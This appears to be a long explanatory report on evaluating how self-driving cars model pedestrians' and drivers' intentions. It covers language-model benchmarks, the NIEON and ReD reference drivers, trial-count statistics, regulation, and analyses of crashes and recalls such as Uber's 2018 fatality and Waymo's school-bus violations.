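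Late cues were harder because there is nothing to average until they arrive. In one version of the T-junction, both kinds of driver behave identically until the car is close, so the car has to approach slowly and be ready to stop. In the hardest version, a driver who intends to go first brakes gently, as if giving way, then does the opposite as soon as the car acts on that signal. Averaging is harmful here because the early observations all point to the same wrong answer. Success fell from 90% to 40% for Qwen and from 90% to 60% for DeepSeek. Gemini stayed near 100%, which suggests to Kumar that it waited for a signal that the driver had committed.

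Kumar regards waiting for commitment as the mark of theory of mind. But the expert does this by following a few fixed rules, such as creeping forward to see what the other car does. A car could follow the same rule without representing what any driver wants or believes. So although a low score shows that a model makes poor use of other people's movements, a high score doesn't prove that it has theory of mind.

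The benchmark also leaves out cameras, traffic with more than two parties, and real people. The scripted opponents have no beliefs about the car, so they can't misunderstand it. All six language models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

### Compare the car with a competent driver

Some collisions are unavoidable, so the assessor compares the car with a *reference driver model*, a simulation of a careful and competent human driver in the same situation.

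The simplest version responds after a fixed time. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of research on how people time their actions in traffic, cites evidence that a model of this kind started braking later than human drivers did in real near-misses. A car could outperform that model and still respond more slowly than ordinary drivers.

Small differences in response time can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a pedestrian appears 15 m ahead of a reference driver who is travelling at 36 km/h and brakes at 8 m/s²:

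| Response time | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.8 s | Stops in time |
| 1.0 s | 16 km/h |
| 1.2 s | 26 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 36 km/h |

A car that hit her at 20 km/h would do better than a driver who responded in 1.2 seconds but worse than one who responded in 1.0 seconds.

Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, represents a driver who is not impaired and always has her eyes on the conflict. Since nobody is always attentive, this is a higher standard than the average driver. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that her response time is measured from when events depart from what she expected, and that she responds faster if they do so abruptly. Kusano and colleagues also had the model try braking, swerving left and swerving right, and kept whichever turned out best, which real drivers can't know in advance. They require Waymo's car to do at least about as well as NIEON in each group of scenarios,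 but not in every scenario.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested Waymo's car and NIEON on 16 conflicts based on ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The car avoided 12 of the collisions and NIEON 10. They estimate that the car removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON 84%. The difference of two collisions could easily be chance, since 12 out of 16 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 48% to 93%. Kusano and colleagues were already citing NIEON's 84% in 2022, so the comparison seems to describe software about four years old.

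The 16 conflicts also exclude those that the car never entered. According to Waymo, its car prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another driver turn left. The comparison with NIEON therefore omits the stage when anticipating what people will do is most useful, before there is an emergency.

In June 2026, Waymo introduced a more advanced reference driver called ReD, the model that Schumann and colleagues developed with TU Delft. NIEON mainly determines when a driver responds. ReD also updates its forecast of the other vehicle, chooses between braking and swerving, and can change its plan partway through.

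Schumann and colleagues tuned ReD by hand on two situations, a car ahead that brakes suddenly and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it, without retuning, on the car turning at a red light. That scenario had two variants, each with data from 26 people in a Canadian driving simulator. ReD's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the drivers'. Like them, it avoided most collisions when the other car set off from the stop line, and often collided when the car came through without stopping.

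ReD also makes some of the same mistakes as people. Most drivers in a Leeds simulator hit an oncoming car that headed straight at them, and the model did so in 82% of runs. When the researchers let the model consider ten times as many plans, it collided in only 52%. This is a problem for using such a model as a standard of competence, because the more closely it matches typical drivers, the more of their errors count as competent driving. Somebody has to decide how well a competent driver should plan.

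Schumann and colleagues tested ReD against one other vehicle at a time, with no pedestrians, and assumed that the other vehicle would not react. In terms of the five depths, ReD has a motion forecast shaped by traffic rules but no reaction model. It can be a standard for escaping a collision, but not yet for working out with a pedestrian who goes first. The simulated road users of Markkula and colleagues are a better starting point for that.

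### When a company supplies its own yardstick

Waymo built NIEON, helped build ReD (four of its seven authors work there), and uses both to judge its own car. A company has good reasons to do this, since it has the data and can't wait for somebody else to define competent driving. Waymo has published its methods and released ReD's research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can check the model, but a rival company may not be able to use the code to approve its own cars.

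A company may make many defensible choices that all happen to favour its car, and this is a bigger risk than cheating. It chooses which conflicts to include, how to group them and how soon the reference driver responds. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that applying NIEON to some scenarios takes expert judgement. Waymo says that ReD runs without human annotation, which removes some of this discretion, although people still choose its settings.

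An independent assessor could fix the reference driver's settings before seeing the car's results, keep some encounters secret, and publish how the verdict changes with those settings. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) goes further in its comments on draft type-approval rules, arguing that regulators should set acceptable levels of safety and leave manufacturers to show that they meet them.

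### Count enough trials

If a car fails in a fraction p of encounters, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence, about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a car with 200 encounters a day would fail about twice a day. To show that it fails less than once a year, the assessor would need about 219,000 trials with no failures, or roughly 346,000 with one.

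The trials also have to be independent, and variations on the same scene are not. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 10 scenes with 30 variations each. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of variations per scene and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.5, the 300 trials are worth only about 19, and a clean record allows a failure rate of about 14%.

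Removal tests need even more runs, because they measure the difference between two low collision rates. Suppose removing the belief model doubles the collision rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The assessor needs about 23,500 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Giving both versions the same simulated people and starting positions can reduce the number of runs needed.

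This many runs is practical in simulation but not on a test track, so Waymo runs most of its collision tests in simulation and uses the track to check the results. However, more runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. They don't correct the errors caused by simulated pedestrians who behave unlike real ones.

### What regulators ask for

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under the rules, a car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) also requires manufacturers to manage safety systematically, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, present a documented safety case, and monitor their cars after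 launch.

The rules do not prescribe how to model people, or even how to define a competent driver. Under wording proposed for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they apply the competent-driver concept. They may use a reference driver, a list of competent behaviours or both, with no approach presumed better. One company could therefore rely on ReD, while another could pass without a reference driver or any model of what people believe.

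Britain prefers to judge behaviour. Its draft safety principles, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), hold cars to the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers, which is higher than that of the average driver. A car should predict hazards, behave in ways that other road users understand, interact safely with them, and respond to instructions from emergency services. The government rejected a numerical target, partly because small trial fleets can't collect enough data to show whether they have met one. The consultation closed on 9 September, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expected the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

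The British draft also requires any comparison with human drivers to use people and places representative of Great Britain. This is sensible, since pedestrians in Leeds and Munich behaved so differently. ReD would need checking against British drivers beyond those in the Leeds simulator.

Judging behaviour resembles a driving test, which creates a problem when the candidate is a machine. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a standard based on drivers good enough to start training as examiners. An examiner can judge a human candidate from a short drive because she can assume he understands people in all sorts of situations she hasn't tested. She can't assume this of a machine, so she needs to test it in many more encounters, including strange ones.

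In the United States, federal guidance is voluntary, and the regulator is taking comments on a revision until at least July 2027.

Even binding rules may require something without providing a way to check it. ETSC made this complaint about a requirement for anticipatory behaviour in the draft it reviewed, and in September 2026 Britain pointed out that some requirements in the new UN regulation had no specific assessment. A removal test could help by comparing when a car slows for children near an ice cream van with its goal inference on and off. If the car slows no earlier with the inference on, the manufacturer can't use that inference as evidence that the car anticipates hazards.

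## Investigate failures in which the machine misread people

Some encounters will go wrong on the street no matter how many an assessor tests. Some collisions happen because the car misunderstood the other person, though people can give that explanation after nearly any collision. In other cases, a simpler forecast would have been enough, or the car should have followed a traffic rule without trying to work out what anyone wanted.

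### Three questions to ask

Suppose the car hits the woman at the kerb. An investigator can sort the failure by asking:

1. What did the car predict that she would do?
2. What did it do with that prediction?
3. Would a deeper model of her have prevented the collision, or would a plain rule have been enough?

If the car predicted that she would cross and carried on anyway, a better predictor would not have helped. If it wrongly predicted that she would wait, the mistake was dangerous only because the car used the prediction to drive faster than its safety margins allowed.

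Engineers can answer the third question by rerunning the encounter in simulation, once with the deeper model and once with the rule. They should also run both through ordinary traffic, because almost any rule looks good when judged only by a collision it would have prevented.

Some collisions did not involve misreading a person. In Santa Monica, for example, an SUV hid the girl until she was almost in front of the car, so the car had no earlier movement from which to predict her path.

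Outside video doesn't show what a car predicted. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, NHTSA therefore asked for video that shows the car's planned path alongside the paths it predicted for other road users. It also asked for an explanation of each decision and footage of anything remote staff did.

The public usually sees much less than this. The main source is the recall filing, a short form on which the manufacturer itself describes a safety defect and its remedy. For driverless cars, a recall is often just a software update. Companies don't file a report when a prediction prevents a collision, so these cases can show how modelling goes wrong, but not whether it does more harm than good.

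### When the forecast is useless

In November 2007, two driverless cars collided at low speed in a race held in California by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Cornell's car, Skynet, was stopping and starting because its software had registered an obstacle that wasn't there. MIT's car, Talos, went round Skynet and was moving back towards its lane as Skynet set off again.

The two teams investigated together, and Fletcher and colleagues published the results in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (2008). They found three main causes: the software had trouble detecting slow-moving vehicles, failed to anticipate the other vehicle's intent, and gave too much weight to staying in lane compared with keeping clear of the other car.

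Talos could have avoided the collision without modelling Skynet's intentions, although the second cause seems to call for it. A car that accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² covers 1 m in the first second and 4 m in the first two. If Talos had kept out of the space that a stopped car could reach, it would not have needed to know why Skynet had stopped or when it meant to go. Talos would still have had to recognise that the object beside it was a car, because a concrete barrier would not need that space.

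In a more serious case, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the safety board's final report in 2019, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classed her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because it made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

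The software based its forecast on these classes. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Each time it reclassified her, it also stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not build a record of her moving steadily across the road.

Uber's software assigned the pedestrian a goal based on how it classified her, rather than only extrapolating her motion, and the goal was wrong. A constant-velocity model would probably have done better, since it needs only two positions and doesn't depend on what the object is. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, she would have covered about 8 m between the first detection and the impact. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was about 52 m away and traveling at 45 mph (20 m/s). With a response time of 0.3 seconds and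 braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed about 35 m to stop.

The second question reveals a separate failure. The software predicted a collision about 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking at her phone, which the safety board gave as the probable cause of the crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked fully as soon as it predicted the collision, it would have hit her at a little under 30 mph, with roughly half the energy. A perfect model of Herzberg's intentions would not have fixed this part of the design.

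### Wrong guesses about who will give way

A Google car hit the side of a bus in Mountain View, California, in February 2016. The car had moved to the right of its lane to turn, found sandbags in the way, and waited for some traffic to pass. It then pulled back towards the middle at less than 2 mph, in front of the bus, which was coming up behind at about 15 mph. The company said the car had detected the bus but predicted that the bus would yield. The test driver had also seen the bus and expected it to yield.

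So a person with an ordinary theory of mind made the same mistake as the software. Google said its cars would treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield, which is a more accurate reaction model. But even if buses yield nine times out of ten, a car that pulls out every time would eventually be hit. At 2 mph, the car could have stopped in about 30 cm, so it could have edged out as far as the bus's path and gone further only if it detected the bus slowing. The same precaution applies when a car merges in front of a driver who may be looking at her phone.

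The June 2022 crash involving Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, is more awkward, because the car used its prediction to stop. The car was turning left across oncoming traffic on a green light in San Francisco. A Toyota was approaching in a right-turn lane at about 40 mph, where the limit was 25. The Cruise car braked hard in the middle of the junction because it predicted that the Toyota would turn right into the same street. The Toyota went straight and hit it. People in both cars had minor injuries.

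Cruise recalled the software in 80 cars. It said in its filing that the software could wrongly predict another vehicle's path during such a turn, or react too little when a road user suddenly changed path. Cruise had already updated the cars before filing.

A deeper model could have helped here, because the Toyota's speed was evidence about its driver's goal. A car taking a corner with a radius of 10 m at 40 mph (18 m/s) would need a sideways acceleration of about 32 m/s², roughly four times what tyres can provide on a dry road. It would have to slow to about 20 mph first. As long as the Toyota wasn't braking hard, its speed was evidence against the right turn that its lane suggested, and the software should have taken both into account.

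A rule could also have prevented the crash. The Cruise car could have assumed that the Toyota might go straight on, whatever lane it was in, and waited for a gap long enough for the Toyota's measured speed. If the turn takes four seconds, a car approaching at 25 mph covers 45 m in that time, and one at 40 mph covers 72 m. The rule has to apply before the car enters the junction, because stopping halfway across may be as dangerous as going on.

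### An inference that overrode a rule

In much of the United States, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Children may be crossing, and the bus may hide them.

Waymo's cars normally obeyed this rule. The company had also designed them not to hold up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. For a long time, the two aims didn't cause this problem. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives Waymo's account of how they came into conflict.

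In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a software release, dated 20 August, that changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. Using these predictions, a car stopping or waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

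The first known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. The recall filing of 10 December covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo knew of no collisions.

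This happened more often than it led to a citation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. In the incident that led to the federal investigation, a car came out of a side street and turned left around the front of a stopped bus, close to students getting off.

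The software's inference about the bus may have been correct. A school bus driver wants to leave once the children are on board, and a car stopped in front of the bus may well be in the way. But the car would have had to wait even if the software had understood the driver's intentions perfectly, because the rule exists to protect the children. Predicting what the bus will do doesn't reveal whether a child is walking round the far side of it.

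Waymo therefore fixed the problem mainly with a rule. Its cars no longer prioritize getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The fault also shows why engineers can't test a predictor and a planner separately. The feature that avoided blocking buses hadn't changed, and the new predictor may have been more accurate on average than the old one, but the cars still became worse at obeying the law. To check such a rule, engineers can keep the scene fixed, with the bus's arm out, and feed the planner extreme predictions, such as that the bus is about to reverse or that an ambulance is trying to get past. If any of these predictions makes the car drive past the bus, the planner is treating the rule as a preference.

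### Violations after the fix

When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But Austin's school district had reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the update, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. A week later, the regulator emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and whether it had stopped driving at the times when children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

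The violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* (an investigation of whether a recall worked) covering 2,895 vehicles. The regulator says most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

The higher count after the update may reflect the much longer period it covers. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. If the regulator's count runs up to the start of the query, it includes about 36 school weeks after the update. With the same number of cars on the road, most incidents would fall in the later period even if the update had cut the weekly rate by almost three quarters. Only the regulator and Waymo can work out the actual rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the published document hides the total. It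 also reports Waymo's statement that its cars have had no citations since March.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on the morning of 12 January. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a query to *remote assistance*, off-site staff who answer questions from the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

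So the car had done the right thing before it asked. The agent then answered a factual question incorrectly, and the car acted on that answer. As far as the account shows, neither misread anybody's intention.

Waymo could have made the car harder to mislead. Suppose its cameras indicate a 90% chance that the signals are active. Suppose also that agents answer "No" to 5% of active buses and 99% of inactive ones. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

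(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.045 / 0.144 ≈ 0.31

A 31% chance that children are boarding is far too high for the car to keep driving. It could query a second agent or wait a minute for the bus to leave.

Five other drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied, so a car that inferred from their behaviour that it was all right to go would also have been wrong. Waymo may be right that its cars break this rule less often than people do, but that is a poor reason to let a car infer that it needn't follow the rule.

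### An officer hidden from view

A car can also interpret an instruction correctly and then fail to keep following it. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software because of a fault at intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, the recall followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer before something temporarily blocked its view of him. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, which the company finished updating on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

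Here the car recognised the gesture and accepted the officer's authority, so a better gesture classifier would not have been enough. The car needed to keep treating the instruction as valid when it couldn't see the officer. Human drivers do this easily. If a lorry passes between you and an officer who has just told you to stop, you assume he is still there and still wants you to stop.

How long a car should assume that an officer's instruction still applies after losing sight of him depends on how long officers hold traffic. Suppose that they hold it for 30 seconds on average, and that a hold is equally likely to end at any moment. The chance that the instruction still applies after the officer has been hidden for t seconds is exp(−t/30), which is 90% after three seconds and 37% after half a minute. A car that follows the traffic light as soon as it loses sight of him is in effect treating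 this probability as zero.

That calculation is a small model of the officer's intentions, but a rule would be safer. The car could treat every "stop" as lasting until somebody with authority releases it. Officers sometimes leave without waving everyone on, so the car also needs a way to end the wait, such as contacting remote assistance once the view is clear and nobody is directing traffic. Fixing this fault, unlike the school-bus one, means storing more information about people, but only what they have asked the car to do, which is far short of a belief model.

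### A police car that zigzags

California's highway police sometimes hold back traffic with a *traffic break*, or rolling roadblock. An officer drives in front of the traffic with lights flashing and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This clears a stretch of road ahead so that others can remove debris or deal with a crash. In November 2026, a Waymo car caught behind a traffic break tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

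A system that forecasts only motion would treat a slow vehicle that keeps changing lanes as an obstacle with a gap beside it. A system that also infers goals could do better. One-year-olds seem to assume that people pursue their goals efficiently. Weaving is a very inefficient way to travel, so on that assumption the driver must have another goal, and wanting to keep everyone behind would explain the weaving.

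But a driver doesn't need to work all of this out. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls being "plenty confused" by his first traffic break. He didn't know why the officer wanted him to stay back, but he took a police car swerving about with its lights on as a sign that he probably should, so he slowed down and stayed behind.

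A designer could write a rule that the car must slow down and not pass when an emergency vehicle ahead is behaving oddly. Existing rules against overtaking on the shoulder would also have stopped this car. Hogan thinks there are a million more such situations, and that companies will have to solve them as they come, "recall by recall". If so, lists of rules will always be incomplete, which is a good argument for deeper modelling. For example, a vision-language model might recognise that the police were holding back traffic, which would give the car a good reason to slow down.

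The beliefs of people further down the road matter too. Hogan points out that workers or police may think a road is effectively closed. Someone picking up debris behind a traffic break has little reason to look for oncoming cars, so a car that got past the police would meet people unusually likely to step into its path and would need wider margins than usual. It could apply them without modelling any particular worker's beliefs, as long as it recognised the road as a place where nobody expected traffic.

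### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, some blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes the stoppages to the cars' inability to operate without working signals.

This would make it a failure of negotiation. Drivers in California must treat an intersection where the traffic lights are out as an all-way stop, where whoever arrives first goes first. When several cars arrive together, or people ignore the rule, drivers have to judge who is giving way. A car without a good reaction model may wait indefinitely to be certain, like the cautious players in the game of chicken.

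Waymo gave a different explanation at the time. It said its cars were already designed to treat dark traffic lights as all-way stops, and had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out at once, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

A small imbalance is enough to cause a backlog. If cars send 25 requests a minute and staff can answer 20, 300 cars are waiting after an hour, and the last of them waits another 15 minutes. Stopped cars also make junctions more confusing, which may prompt more requests from the cars behind them.

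The two explanations overlap, because a car that could judge more reliably whose turn it was would have had less need to ask. Waymo's planned remedy was mostly to tell its cars when there was a power cut in the area, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That may be enough if the cars had hesitated because they didn't know why the lights were out, but it would help much less if they had been unsure what other drivers would do. An investigator could find out which it was by checking what the cars asked and whether other drivers had been waiting for them to go.

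Better modelling would mainly have improved progress in this case, though a stationary car in a junction can also hold up an ambulance.

### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo's first recall for driving into freeway construction zones. It describes the failures without mentioning anybody's intentions, although road works also involve workers and temporary instructions. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned road works. On one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. Waymo says that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

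A car can obey a "ramp closed" sign without any idea of who put it there. Signs and cones are messages from people, so a critic could still say that the cars failed to understand what the workers wanted. But if the software missed the sign, a richer model of road workers would not have helped. The role of the "other hazards" is a little less clear because the filing doesn't specify them. If a car swerved between the cones because it wrongly predicted that another driver was about to move into its lane, a misread intention did contribute.

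Waymo updated the software in June to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. According to Rivers, its cars were still involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called this an "imminent hazard" and banned the cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then took them off freeways nationwide, and at the end of November it was still working on a fix. When a company has tried to correct a fault and its cars keep repeating it, keeping them away from the places where it occurs is a better remedy than more modelling.

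### More modelling, less modelling or a firm rule

| Failure | What the machine assumed or inferred | What it did as a result | What the case argues for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos and Skynet, 2007 | A nearly stationary car was a fixed obstacle | Moved back in | Bounds on where a stopped car can go |
| Uber, 2018 | A goal that depended on the pedestrian's changing class | Kept going | Less: forecast from her movement |
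| Google and the bus, 2016 | The bus would yield | Pulled out | A way out if the forecast is wrong |
| Cruise, 2022 | The other car would turn, because of its lane | Stopped mid-turn | More: use its speed as well |
| School buses, 2025 | The waiting car was blocking a priority vehicle | Drove on | A rule that inference can't override |
| Hidden officer, 2026 | Probably that the instruction had lapsed | Stopped waiting | More: remember the instruction |
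| Traffic break, 2026 | Probably that the police car was slow traffic | Tried to overtake | More, as a reason to hold back |
| Power cut, 2025 | It might not be safe to go | Waited | More, mainly for progress |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Perhaps nothing about people | Drove in | Better recognition and priorities |

In six of these nine cases, the machine used a mistaken or irrelevant judgement about somebody else as a reason to go. Better judgements would have prevented some of these failures. But a car that can go safely only if it judges people correctly will eventually misjudge someone, so the more general remedy is to limit which judgements can permit it to go.

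In most of the cases that call for more modelling, the car already had the evidence, such as the Toyota's speed, the officer's earlier signal or the police car's flashing lights. The extra modelling would have given it a reason to hold back. If the model is wrong, the usual result is a delay, but Cruise's crash shows that stopping can be dangerous in some places. A car should therefore use such predictions before it enters a junction, while waiting is still harmless.

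A car should not let its inferences about people override a traffic rule that meets three conditions. The rule protects people whom the car may be unable to see or predict, the car can check whether the rule applies without guessing what anyone wants, and obeying the rule when it isn't needed does little harm. The stop arm of a school bus meets all three. So does an officer's "stop", provided the car has some way of finding out when it no longer applies. The rule that the first car to arrive at a dark junction goes first meets none of them very well, because it depends on how others behave, and a car that took its turn regardless could cause a crash.

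Firm rules will sometimes give the wrong result. An ambulance may be stuck behind a car that is waiting for a school bus, or a police officer may want the car to drive past the bus to clear the road. The designer can allow for the officer, because the car can observe an instruction from someone with authority and confirm it before moving. The ambulance is harder to allow for. The car could pull over without passing the bus if there is room, but otherwise the ambulance has to wait until the children are clear, and that delay could occasionally seriously harm a patient. But a car that may pass a school bus whenever it infers that an emergency driver wants to get by has the same fault that led to Waymo's recall.

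## Measure what happens when people misread the machine

A self-driving car can correctly infer what everyone around it intends to do and still end up in a crash because someone misread the car. The driver behind might expect it to go when it stops, or a pedestrian might take a pause as an invitation to cross when the car is only waiting for its route to load. An investigator who checks only the car's predictions will miss the person's mistake.

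### Stops with no visible reason

For *The Halting Problem*, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen looked for such misunderstandings in 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos, studying individual sequences in depth (University of Copenhagen, 2023). The cars sometimes failed to give way, and sometimes failed to go when another driver gave way to them.

Brown (2024) explains in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that drivers use changes in speed and position to make and accept offers, make requests and show urgency. A stop also communicates something to other people, whether or not the car's designer intended it to. When a human driver stops, others can usually see the reason, such as a queue, a red light or someone crossing. A driverless car may stop because its software is uncertain about an object or because the car has reached the edge of its mapped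 area, and nobody outside can see that.

Suppose the car stops for this kind of reason beside the woman at the kerb. She may think it has stopped for her. An oncoming driver who wants to turn across its path may think it is letting him through, and the driver behind may assume it is about to move off again. Once the uncertainty is resolved, the car may set off just as the woman and the oncoming driver act on what they took to be an offer. The stop itself was safe, in that the car could not have hit anyone while stationary.

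A sudden stop gives the driver behind less time to react. Suppose two cars are travelling at 10 m/s with 10 m between them, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for something the driver behind can't see. The front car stops in 6.25 m. If she brakes at 6 m/s², she needs 8.3 m to stop, which leaves her 7.9 m, or 0.8 seconds, to react. She might manage that if she has noticed a pedestrian at the kerb and half expects the car to stop. If the stop surprises her and she takes 1.5 seconds, she hits the car at about 33 km/h. If the front car had braked at 2 m/s², she would have had nearly 2.6 seconds.

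Safety margins that rely on full braking therefore put the driver behind at risk, which is a good reason to use forecasts to slow down early.

YouTube footage can't show how often any of this happens, because people upload the rides they find interesting. The cars in the footage are also at least three years old.

### People who make room for robots

Delivery robots on pavements cause the same kind of confusion at walking pace. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) uses video recordings to study how people respond to them. Most people adjusted only slightly and briefly, or practically ignored the robot. The robots got through because people on the street accommodated them, which the researchers describe as granting the robots passage.

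In *Understanding Robot Autonomy in Public*, Reeves says the team deliberately chose to study mundane encounters. Earlier work had mostly covered more striking moments, such as people helping robots in the snow or vandalising them. Mundane encounters matter for measuring safety because an incident log won't show that a man pulled his suitcase aside to let a robot by. A company could report a year without collisions and credit its software, even though passers-by had prevented them by moving out of the way.

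Some people can't make room for a robot. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide stops in the middle of a pavement 1.5 m wide. Most walkers can squeeze through the 45 cm left on each side, but the gap is too narrow for a wheelchair. The robot meets the standard of passive safety because it isn't moving, yet a wheelchair user may have to go into the road to get round it.

Researchers have to be on the street to count such cases. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked with robots in crowded city streets. They argue that field studies have often relied on controlled experiments with prototypes or on robots operated by a hidden person, whereas commercial robots follow changing routes that researchers can't set. An observer who walks with a robot could record who moved aside in each encounter, how far, and whether the robot would have stopped in time if nobody had moved.

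### How often drivers hit them from behind

Companies in the United States must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) classifies 1,493 of these crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. In 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes, another vehicle ran into the automated one. When the automated vehicle that was hit had no safety driver, it was stopped in 78% of cases and slowing down in 9%.

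The equivalent figure for human drivers is 50%, because a rear-end crash between two cars has one car in front and one behind. The 97% for driverless cars could mean that they brake unpredictably, or that they rarely run into the car ahead. A driver who never ran into anybody would have a figure of 100% however smoothly she braked. To separate the two explanations, we need to know how often per mile driverless cars are hit from behind and how often they hit the car in front.

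Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) worked this out in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. They read the description of each automated-vehicle crash and kept those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

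| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into another vehicle | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle ran into it | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

So the 97% figure is high mainly because the cars rarely run into anyone. They also seem to be hit from behind less often than human drivers, but that ratio rests on 13 crashes, and its interval just includes no difference. Slower roads may also explain part of it. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

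A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's own researchers is less favourable. ScienceBlog reports that it found a slight increase in Waymo cars being struck from behind in Phoenix. Together, these results suggest that other drivers hit Waymo's cars about as often as they hit other cars, or somewhat less, and do not support the idea that driverless cars cause a wave of rear-end crashes.

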